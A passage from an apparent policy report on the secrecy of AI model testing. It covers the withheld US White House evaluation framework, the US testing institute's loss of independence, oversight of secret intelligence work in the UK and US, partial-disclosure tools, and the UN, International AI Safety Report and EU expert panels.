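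The White House science office released the first records within two weeks, 132 pages with almost all of the text redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

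On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records that it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, goes through the government's list:

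| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

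An official implied in August that the framework was unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of national security over it. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or the government may have classified the document afterwards. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. A judge could ask when any classification took place and who at the companies had read the framework, since classified information is normally open only to people with a security clearance.

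The claim of privileged advice depends on which privilege the government means. American courts protect advice given before a decision so that officials can speak freely, but this generally doesn't let an agency hide the finished rules it applies. The government also invokes the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One*, which covers another dispute, explains that courts treat this privilege as harder to overcome. In a third case, over a legal memo on military strikes on boats, a judge this autumn rejected two weaker privilege claims but was still considering the presidential one.

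The list of records alone shows that the earliest message naming trusted partners predates the finished framework by five weeks, so officials were clearing companies for early access before they had settled the rules. The government pointed to the draft order from May to explain the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The list contains no record described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

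### The US testing institute and the White House

The United States also has a civilian testing institute, which used to publish some of its findings. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* lists its tasks at the time, which included making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

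The institute stopped publishing its assessments before it took that name. Soon after Trump signed the June order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to suspend publication while they implemented the order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had the institute take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Its staff kept testing models internally. Some officials resented the change because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the institute.

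The institute's leadership has been unstable too. In April, the White House asked a new director to resign days after his appointment. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been standing in since. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISSI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

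In October, the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports the official explanation that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made it necessary to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. That month, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI.

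On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who did not want to be named. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

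Critics fear that political appointees or the AI industry could now influence the institute's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it the attention and money it needs. None of these reports shows that anyone has changed a test result. But the institute no longer publishes its results, so other researchers can't compare them with their own, and outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change.

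### Which parts need to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the review secret. A test of hacking skill may use flaws in software that banks and hospitals still run. If a model finds new flaws, a detailed report could lead attackers to them before they are fixed. Foreign intelligence services would like to know what American models can do, and the US government may want to use those abilities itself. A columnist at Semafor argues that the main purpose of the review is to give the government a head start in cyberattack and defence, "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

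Secrecy also makes cheating harder. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, which makes the score a poor guide to how the model would do on new ones. Even knowing just the procedure can be enough to cheat. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road, and they could tell that the readings were far too high because the legal limit was public. The example supports hiding and varying the test items while publishing the standard.

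In the American review, though, developers have the most to gain from gaming the tests, and the order allows officials to share assessments with them. Withholding the framework from everyone else doesn't stop developers from gaming the tests.

The Semafor column also defends the secrecy by arguing that the process is still immature and "there isn't a ball to hide yet". This is a fair warning against reading too much into the framework, but a weaker argument for hiding it, because outside researchers are more useful while officials can still change the tests. The government is also already using the process to decide who gets early access to powerful models. An article that Protect Democracy filed with the court warns that a makeshift process run at the White House's discretion could become the permanent system without outside advice.

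Thresholds are a harder case than procedure. Publishing the exact score at which a model becomes "covered" might reveal to an adversary what the NSA can defend against, or help a developer keep a model just below that score. A description in words would reveal much less. OpenAI publishes one for its own Critical level in cybersecurity, and officials could similarly describe the abilities that make a model "covered" while keeping the score and the test items secret.

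There is less reason to keep the procedure secret. It includes who can submit a model, what officials do with their access, whether a developer can dispute the result, and how the government chooses trusted partners. Publishing these details seems unlikely to help anyone break into a power station. Smaller developers need them to decide whether to take part, and legislators need them to judge whether the scheme is really voluntary. Classified briefings could inform a few members of Congress, but not the companies or the public.

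Whether a particular company took part is even less sensitive, as Altman's remark about Astra shows. Companies or officials might prefer not to reveal that a company declined a review or that nobody asked for one, but the classification order doesn't allow information to be kept secret to avoid embarrassment.

The government has stronger grounds for keeping the names of the trusted partners secret. A list of the utilities with early access to a strong model would help attackers identify those without it, and the government says it drew the names from companies' confidential customer lists. It could still publish how many partners there are, which industries they come from and how it selected them. The security argument for hiding the names is also much weaker once anyone can buy access to the same model.

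Unpatched flaws and test items have to stay secret while they are in use. The public therefore can't judge the quality of the NSA's tests itself and would have to rely on people with security clearances to do so.

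## How have other fields overseen secret work, and what would carry over to AI?

Voters can't inspect the NSA's tests of AI models, just as they can't inspect an intelligence agency's files. Democracies have mostly responded to secrecy in intelligence by letting a few outsiders read the secret files on the public's behalf. The oldest of these arrangements date from the 1970s, so there is a long record of how they work and fail.

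### When can a secret be democratic?

Citizens would approve of some policies that work only in secret, but officials can't ask for their approval without giving the secret away. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described this dilemma in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) and argued that a government may keep a particular fact secret if the public can debate the rule that permits the secrecy. Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes a version that Thompson wrote with Amy Gutmann. Under this version, a government may keep the details of a policy secret, but it must disclose the policy itself and the fact that some details are secret. Citizens judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. For example, a police force could hide which of its cars are unmarked once legislators have openly agreed that it may use unmarked cars.

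The legal scholar David Pozen instead classifies secrets by how much outsiders know about their existence (*Deep Secrecy*, 2010). A secret is shallow if people know that someone is withholding something from them, and deep if they have no idea. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. People can fight a shallow secret by asking for the document, suing for it or voting out whoever is hiding it. They can't do this with a deep secret, since even a freedom of information request has to describe the record it seeks.

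Suppose a developer finds that its model gives real help with making a nerve agent. If the developer discloses the test in the system card and states that it is withholding the score, the secret is shallow, because a committee knows to ask for the score. The secret is deep if the developer leaves the test out altogether. California's SB 53 encourages shallow secrets by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions. But it doesn't require them to publish anything about a model they shelve, so the results a company found most alarming could also be the hardest for outsiders to discover.

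The White House's unpublished testing framework is a shallow secret because the public knows it exists. Keeping it secret is still worse by Thompson's standard than withholding a test score, because the framework is itself the rule. Citizens can't debate how officials should choose a model's "trusted partners" without reading the terms for choosing them. Jenny-Brooke Condon, another legal scholar, warns that shallow secrets can also hide illegal conduct. People may know for years that their government is hiding something and still be unable to stop it.

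Secrets whose existence is also hidden tend to outlast their original justification. In 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence accidentally leaked the details of Afghans who had asked for refuge. A court later banned reporting of the leak and of the ban itself, and the secrecy lasted until July 2025. The Defence Committee's *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay* accepts that a short period of secrecy may have been justified. It finds that the prolonged secrecy displaced public, parliamentary and audit scrutiny while the government made decisions affecting thousands of people and a great deal of public money.

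Sagar's main objection to Thompson is that discussing the reasons for a secret can itself do harm, and the executive estimates that harm. Officials can therefore offer reasons so general that nobody can test them. His example is the total budget of the US intelligence agencies, which the government had refused to publish for decades. A former CIA director told Congress that publishing even a single figure would start a debate about what it included and end in a description of the agencies' work. Officials had overestimated the danger, which became clear only after Congress required publication of the total in 2007. The government has published it every year since, and the agencies' activities remain secret.

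The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska defends some secrecy in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018). She argues that citizens authorise a government to make decisions within certain limits, and that those decisions can be legitimate even if citizens don't know the content of each one. She restricts the argument to shallow secrets, which the public knows exist, and requires some check on officials, such as later disclosure or an oversight committee. In a more recent essay, *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she argues that necessity alone doesn't justify secrecy, because each new threat would then become a reason to lower the bar. More capable AI models appear every few months, so officials would usually have a new threat to cite.

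### Legislators who can read the files

A public rule is of little use unless someone can check that officials follow it. The main British and American arrangements for checking this differ in who chooses the overseers and what those overseers can do when the executive refuses to cooperate.

| Body | Who appoints it | Who controls access | Who decides what is public | If the executive refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
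| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from the Prime Minister's nominees | Ministers, who can veto disclosure | The Prime Minister can remove passages | It can complain to Parliament |
| US intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | The executive, which has a legal duty to inform them | Usually the executive, though each chamber has a procedure for overruling it | They can issue subpoenas and cut budgets |
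| UK reviewer of terrorism legislation | The Home Secretary | The agencies, by cooperation | The reviewer, who must leave out classified details | The reviewer can say so publicly |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president, with the Senate's consent | The agencies, which have a legal duty to cooperate | The board, except for classified details | It can report this to Congress |
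| Advocates at the US surveillance court | The court | The judge and the executive | The executive declassifies the rulings | The judge can reject the government's request |

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament. It oversees seven organisations, including MI5, the foreign intelligence service SIS and the eavesdropping agency GCHQ (*Annual Report 2023–2025*, 2025). Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the committee must send each report to the Prime Minister, who can remove anything that would harm the agencies' work. By convention the Prime Minister responds within ten days, as the ISC (2025) noted when it submitted a report on Iran.

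A Prime Minister who ignores the convention faces no penalty. In October 2019, the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in Britain. He had not cleared it for publication when Parliament dissolved in early November, so people voted in the December election without having seen it. He cleared it after winning, but the old committee no longer existed, and the report wasn't published until a new one formed in July 2020. It criticised the government for not looking for evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. The public knew the report existed, so journalists and opposition politicians could keep asking for it, but the committee had no power to publish it without Johnson's approval.

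In February 2026, the House of Commons gave the Intelligence and Security Committee more control in one case. MPs demanded the government's papers on Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington, and let the committee rule on redactions made for national security or international relations. The committee reported that it approved the redaction in the first document it considered (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2026). By May it had ruled on 337 documents (Paul, *Redactions to Mandelson files ‘too broad’, says watchdog*).

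The committee also complained that the government was removing material for other reasons "far too broadly" and withholding a vetting file. A minister promised to publish the method and grounds for the redactions, according to Nation.Cymru's *Ministers accused of putting ‘obstacles’ in way of truth over Mandelson files* (2026). He said raw vetting data would never be published, because people might stop answering vetters' questions honestly. In November, the Cabinet Office's top official, Little (2026), told the committee's chair that the police had cleared more of the papers for release and that officials would discuss any security redactions with the committee. The case suggests that a legislature can trust its own committee with the final word on security redactions, but it also shows that the government still has considerable influence because it chooses which papers the committee gets.

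The government can also influence the ISC through the Cabinet Office, which controls the committee's staff and money even though the committee oversees parts of it. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) called this the root of its problems. Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026) records a minister saying in April that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget increase the committee requested. The increase helps with the workload, but the Cabinet Office still controls the committee's money.

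The American committees have larger staffs and stronger legal powers, but a president can still withhold information from most of their members. For especially sensitive covert action, the law allows the president to brief only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and of its intelligence committee. Pozen describes how the George W. Bush administration extended this practice to other subjects and stopped the eight from consulting their security-cleared staff or colleagues. The briefings led to little resistance. Most members of the Senate committee learned from the press that the president had authorised wiretapping without warrants.

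Pozen's simplest remedy is to let cleared staff attend the briefings. This would matter even more for AI, since few legislators could judge on their own whether a test had drawn out a model's best performance.

Sagar's deeper objection is that the public can't see the mistakes of a committee that meets in secret, and better access wouldn't change that. Members from the president's party may protect him, while his opponents may leak whatever embarrasses him, and the public can't tell whether either is happening. Mokrosinska suggests giving opposition members a real role, as Germany does by rotating the chair between the majority and the minority, or letting a small group pass its concerns to a larger one. These measures would make collusion harder, but citizens would still have to take the committee's word for much of what it found, which is why Sagar thinks democracies also depend on leaks.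 SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers doesn't cover AI company employees who go to legislators or the press.

### Reviewers who can publish a verdict

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is usually a senior barrister who does the job part-time. The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer and must present the reviewer's annual report to Parliament. The reviewer has a high security clearance but no statutory power to demand documents, and so must rely on the agencies to cooperate.

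The UK's system of independent review worked well in 2016, when Parliament was debating whether to let the intelligence agencies keep collecting communications and other data in bulk. The opposition wanted someone independent to check whether the agencies needed these powers. David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, formed a small security-cleared team that included a technical expert and a barrister experienced in challenging secret evidence. They examined about 60 case studies from the agencies, along with internal documents, and reported within a few months. Anderson found a proven operational case for three of the four powers. For the fourth, hacking into equipment in bulk, he found the case distinct but not yet proven. He also recommended a standing panel of technical advisers, and the government accepted.

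Legislators couldn't read most of the case studies, but they got a clear answer to a narrow question before the final votes on the bill. A legislature would want a similar answer about an AI company's claim that its safeguards work. Anderson's result was easier to believe because it didn't give the agencies everything they had asked for.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. Its best-known report, from January 2014, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The board's majority concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

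The telephone programme also shows a gap in Thompson's test. The statute behind it was public, so citizens had in theory debated the rule, but a court had secretly interpreted the word "relevant" in the statute to cover the records of nearly everyone's calls. The board began its study only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents in June 2013. Pozen had already proposed that governments disclose their legal interpretations as well as their policies, because what officials believe they may do is a good guide to what they will do. Similarly, a published threshold in a safety framework is of little use to readers if the company doesn't disclose how it defines "significant risk" in practice.

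In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs three for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a district judge ruled in May that their dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. The board's legal right to see files was of limited use once it had too few members to act. A law that creates an AI reviewer would therefore need to protect the reviewer from dismissal and say who takes over if the post falls vacant.

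### An advocate for the people outside

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some kinds of surveillance in closed proceedings. For most of its history the judges heard only from the government. Since 2015, the court has had to keep a list of at least five people who can obtain clearance and argue as "friends of the court". A judge normally appoints one when a case raises a new or significant question of law. The advocate sees the government's application and whatever else the judge considers relevant, subject to the rules on classified information.

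In 2018, such advocates challenged the FBI's rules for searching communications that the government had collected from foreigners abroad. The FBI often searched for Americans in these communications without keeping the separate records of those searches that the law required. The judge agreed that the rules were inadequate. An appeals court upheld the finding on record-keeping in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules. The government later published redacted versions of both rulings.

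Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp because it approves nearly every request. Pozen answers that the approval rate leaves out the changes judges demand before they approve, and that officials prepare more carefully when they know a judge will read their work. Both points are fair, but an outsider can't easily tell from the approval rate whether a court is careful or lenient.

Cleared advocates can challenge only the evidence the government gives the judge. In one British case, MI5 testified under oath that it had neither confirmed nor denied that a man known as Agent X was its informant. In fact, one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was (Lawless, 2026, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). The BBC could contradict the testimony because its journalist had been in the conversation. An advocate with only MI5's file would probably have missed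 the false statement.

The surveillance court still has a power that committees and reviewers lack. If the government won't give the judge enough information, the judge can refuse permission, and the surveillance can't lawfully go ahead. When the executive withholds information from a committee or a reviewer, it hinders their work without losing permission for something it wants.

In AI, an advocate could be useful when a developer and a testing institute discuss a release in private, since both may want the talks to go smoothly. An advocate with access to the same results could argue for delay on behalf of people who would bear the risk but have no part in the talks. However, the advocate would need a decision-maker to address, and under current American law that is usually the developer itself.

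### When a company holds the secret

Intelligence oversight relies on the state's power over its own employees. A parliament can legislate for an agency, question the minister in charge and refuse to fund the agency. OpenAI doesn't need money from a parliament, and no minister is responsible for what it does.

A security clearance would also be of limited use, because a developer's own test results are normally confidential rather than classified. To see them, an overseer needs either the company's consent or a legal power to demand them. When METR obtained access by consent, it had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and get OpenAI's approval of its report. A law could instead give reviewers access and punish them for leaking trade secrets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a modest precedent, since it can ask the attorney general to subpoena private companies.

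British oversight has a gap even for secrets that the state holds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not among the seven organisations on the list of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). The department's select committee can question AISI but has no routine access to classified material. The Prime Minister and the ISC could close this gap without a new law, because the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets them extend the ISC's remit through a memorandum of understanding. In the United States, the congressional intelligence committees already oversee the NSA and could ask about its tests of AI models.

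None of these bodies can easily find out what foreign agencies know. The ISC might read everything GCHQ knew about an American model and still not learn what the NSA had found in it, even if British hospitals were using the model.

An AI company's power over its overseers resembles the president's power over the board. A developer that hires an evaluator can let the contract lapse after an unwelcome report, without having to dismiss anyone. The developer also controls the evidence. Sagar notes that officials destroyed documents during the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. States at least have archives and laws on official records, but a company can delete a test log unless a law or contract requires it to keep one. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but this doesn't cover tests they never wrote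 up.

Anderson's review therefore seems the best model to adapt for company secrets. A small technical team would get a narrow question, full access and a deadline, and would publish its answer. Adapting the model would mean giving the team a legal right to the company's records and ensuring that neither the company nor the minister promoting its products controls the appointment. Legislators with clearances are suited to overseeing the secret tests that governments run, but they would have more trouble with a company's raw results, which require specialist staff more than clearances.

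### How to publish part of a secret

Overseers have several ways to tell the public something useful without telling it everything. Each has a weakness that an AI law could anticipate.

A report can have a public part and a classified annex. Pozen notes that the US executive's reports to Congress are typically unclassified, though some come with such an annex. For an AI evaluation, the public part could describe the threat, the types of test and the conclusion, while the annex could contain the working attacks and the test items. Someone needs to read the annex and follow up on it. In 2023, the Intelligence and Security Committee noted that the chairman of the public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing considered the committee the most suitable body to monitor any recommendations he made in secret. The public also needs to know whether reading the annex would change their minds,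 so an overseer who has read both parts could certify that the public part is a fair summary. This would guard against a reassuring public report with an alarming annex, a risk that is especially serious when experts advise a government in secret, as they did on the hydrogen bomb.

In a secure reading room, overseers can study documents but not take them away. Trade negotiators have used such rooms for draft treaties. When the Senate intelligence committee investigated the CIA's treatment of prisoners, its staff read more than six million pages at a site the CIA had leased, on computers the CIA had set up. Hundreds of documents disappeared from the system in 2010, and the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, later said the CIA had removed them. In 2014, the CIA's inspector general found that its employees had improperly entered the part of the network reserved for Senate staff. The committee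 still published a summary of more than 500 pages that December. An AI reviewer would be wise to work on a computer that the developer can't search and keep a list of every file received.

A fixed date for disclosure makes secrecy end without anyone having to ask. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued that publicity usually stops doing harm at some point but continues to bring benefits. Mokrosinska cites Poland, which must review its classified documents every five years. Sagar objects that officials can extend the secrecy by predicting further harm, and that their successors may release only what suits them. Making publication the default and requiring an outside body's consent for any extension would help. Five years is far too long for most AI test results, because the model may be obsolete within one. Disclosure could instead follow an event, such as the repair of a software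 flaw or the model's withdrawal. Instructions for making a dangerous virus might have to stay secret indefinitely.

The simplest tool is a published notice that something has been withheld. The 2013 Act requires each ISC report to state whether the Prime Minister has had anything removed, and the committee marks the gaps with asterisks. Pozen also points to Sweden, where agencies list their documents in a register. A developer could keep a similar register of evaluations, entering each test before running it and later marking the result as published or withheld. An outsider could then see, for example, that the company had run ten tests and published the results of eight, and ask about the other two.

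Sagar would reply that some secrets lose their value as soon as anyone admits they exist. For example, if the public register listed a test of attacks on one make of hospital pump, the entry could tell criminals where to look. The register could instead list the test only as "cyberattack, result withheld", and a reviewer could hold the full entry.

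## What can standing expert panels contribute?

Members of a standing expert panel read what companies, testing institutes and academics have published, judge how far to trust it, and report to governments, most of which lack the staff to do this themselves. The panel usually has no right to see secret evidence. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports have informed climate negotiations since 1990.

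Three panels now do similar work on AI: one at the United Nations, one that writes the *International AI Safety Report*, and one that advises the European Commission under the EU's AI Act. Only the EU panel can trigger a legal demand for a company's evidence.

### The UN panel

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve three-year terms. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one summary report a year and shorter "thematic briefs" when members see a need. The reports must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". Members can therefore tell governments that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, as they did in July 2026, but they can't recommend that governments delay their release.

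The Secretary-General chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Euronews (2026). No more than two may share a nationality, so the United States and China have two members each, although their companies build almost all the leading models. The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. The result was 117 to 2, according to the UN summary of the meeting, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". US opposition limits the panel's influence from the start, because the United States has more authority over frontier developers than any other government.

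The resolution doesn't let the panel demand anything from a company, and it doesn't oblige testing institutes or member states to give the panel documents. It tells members to synthesise and analyse "existing research" and allows them to consult outside experts informally. A member who wanted to check a developer's test score would have no more right to the transcripts than any other reader of the system card. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI.

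In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. It concluded that, without the kind of independent assessment used for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. In September, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and testing institutes to engage with the panel, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reported, but companies are not required to do so.

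The report's central idea is what the panel calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but the evidence arrives more slowly than the technology changes, so they may get it too late to act. For example, the panel finds that AI is gradually lowering the expertise terrorists would need to make a biological weapon, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. A government that waits for proof may not act until after an attack, while one that acts now may restrict useful research because of a danger that turns out to be small.

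The panel describes three ways to get evidence sooner. Testers can have models act in changing environments instead of answering a fixed list of questions. Researchers can look inside models for signs of dangerous behaviour, although outsiders would need deeper access to closed models. Developers and regulators can track what models do after release, for example through incident reports. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", which seems fair, but these methods only shorten the delay in getting evidence. Governments would still have to decide what to do in the meantime, and the panel's mandate doesn't allow it to tell them. It could still help by stating in advance which observations would change its assessment, so that governments could prepare a response to each.

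The UN panel's report is most useful to governments that can't test models themselves. It cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praises the report for giving these countries a common body of evidence. The article also credits the panel with moving the debate from competing opinions to an evidence-based consensus. That is generous, since the panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions on some subjects, including how well governance measures work.

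### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. About 30 countries and the EU, UN and OECD nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Britain's AISI provides the secretariat.

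The report concentrates on what general-purpose AI can do, which risks follow and how well the safeguards work, whereas the UN panel also covers education, farming, languages and economic development. The report's writers have no legal right to a company's files either. Some work on frontier models or have tested them, and may know what to look for in a system card, but they must support their findings with evidence that readers can check.

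Bengio is also one of the UN panel's two chairs, and the panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* as its source for the evidence dilemma. A government that finds the same warning in both reports therefore shouldn't count it as two independent findings. There is still a case for having both, because the safety report can go into technical detail that the UN panel's 40 members, who come from many disciplines, would struggle to agree on, and the panel can bring the results to countries that had no part in the summits.

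### How an alert can open a company's files in the EU

The EU's scientific panel has a closer connection to a regulator. The European Commission selects its members, of whom there may be up to 60, and Article 68 of the AI Act requires them to be independent of every AI provider and to publish a declaration of their interests. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They can also send it a formal warning, which the Act calls a "qualified alert". The procedure has up to four steps:

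1. The panel issues the alert. Under Article 90, it needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact point at the provider.
2. The Commission decides whether to investigate. It must first inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then use its powers, but Article 90 doesn't oblige it to.
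3. The Commission demands information. Article 91 lets it request the documents that the Act requires providers to keep, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can start with a less formal dialogue. A formal request sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
4. The AI Office evaluates the model. Article 92 allows this if the documents don't settle whether the provider has complied, or if the office wants to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert. The Commission can request access to the model and even its source code, and it can appoint members of the panel to do the testing.

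If the evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require safeguards or restrict the model under Article 93. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The panel would often have to issue an alert before seeing the company's files, so it might struggle to find concrete reasons for one. Article 91 partly solves this by letting the panel ask the Commission to demand information on its behalf, if the panel can show that the information is necessary for its work and that the request is proportionate. The Commission can refuse, but neither of the other panels has a similar option.

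Panel members who see a company's files can't freely discuss them. Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations, and public and national security. Authorities must also request only the data they strictly need and delete it once they no longer need it. There is an exception for disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, but a member who relied on it would take a legal risk. In practice, the public would have to learn about most findings from the Commission.

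It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert. Article 90 doesn't require the panel or the Commission to announce one, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the panel hasn't issued any.

| | UN panel | *International AI Safety Report* | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Assess capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Advise the AI Office and warn it of risks |
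| Appointment | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Governments nominate advisers, a separate team writes | Commission selects |
| Non-public evidence | No right to it | No right to it | Through the Commission, if it agrees |
| Effect on decisions | Governments may use or ignore it | Governments may use or ignore it | An alert can lead to an investigation |

### Three records of expert advice

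None of the three AI panels has existed long enough to show how much its advice changes decisions. American government has a longer record of expert advice, and in one case the advisers could see all the relevant secrets.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee, whose members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. They estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed the programme anyway. Six thought the United States should never build such a bomb, while Fermi and Rabi wanted the country to invite others to join it in pledging not to build one.

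President Truman overruled the committee, which had opposed building the hydrogen bomb, in January 1950, and the United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The committee's members had judged the technical prospects well and had all the clearances they needed, but their expertise and access gave them no power over the decision. Truman was entitled to disagree, since whether to build the bomb was a moral and strategic question as well as a technical one. But the committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so voters and most legislators couldn't compare its reasons with his. When the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954, his opposition to the bomb was part of the case against him, which warned future advisers that their advice could be used against them.

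The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity too could only advise, but it had more influence in a dispute over bird flu. In 2011, research teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. That December, the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Both journals held off publishing the papers.

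The board changed its mind the following March, after meeting the researchers, reading revised papers and hearing a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Members had learned that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to the ferrets than many had assumed. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to share the withheld details only with scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

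The reversal may show experts responding sensibly to new evidence or giving way to pressure, and the public record offers some support for each reading. The lack of a channel for sharing the details offers a lesson that is easier to apply to AI. A panel that wants to withhold a dangerous method from the public but share it with the people who defend against it needs such a channel in place beforehand. Without one, its members may have to choose between publishing all the details and sharing them with no one.

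The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, often asks committees of outside experts for advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) examined 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015 at which these committees voted on drugs, medical devices and other products. The FDA ultimately acted against the committee's advice in 22% of cases, and in three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers.

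The committees did not necessarily determine the other 78% of decisions, because the FDA might have reached many of them on its own. The disagreements may be more informative. In November 2020, a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. On the main question, whether the evidence showed that the drug worked, ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved it seven months later, and three members resigned in protest. Because the committee had voted in public on evidence that anyone could read, the FDA had to defend its decision to doctors, patients and Congress, which Truman never had to do when answering his advisers.

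### Members with something to gain

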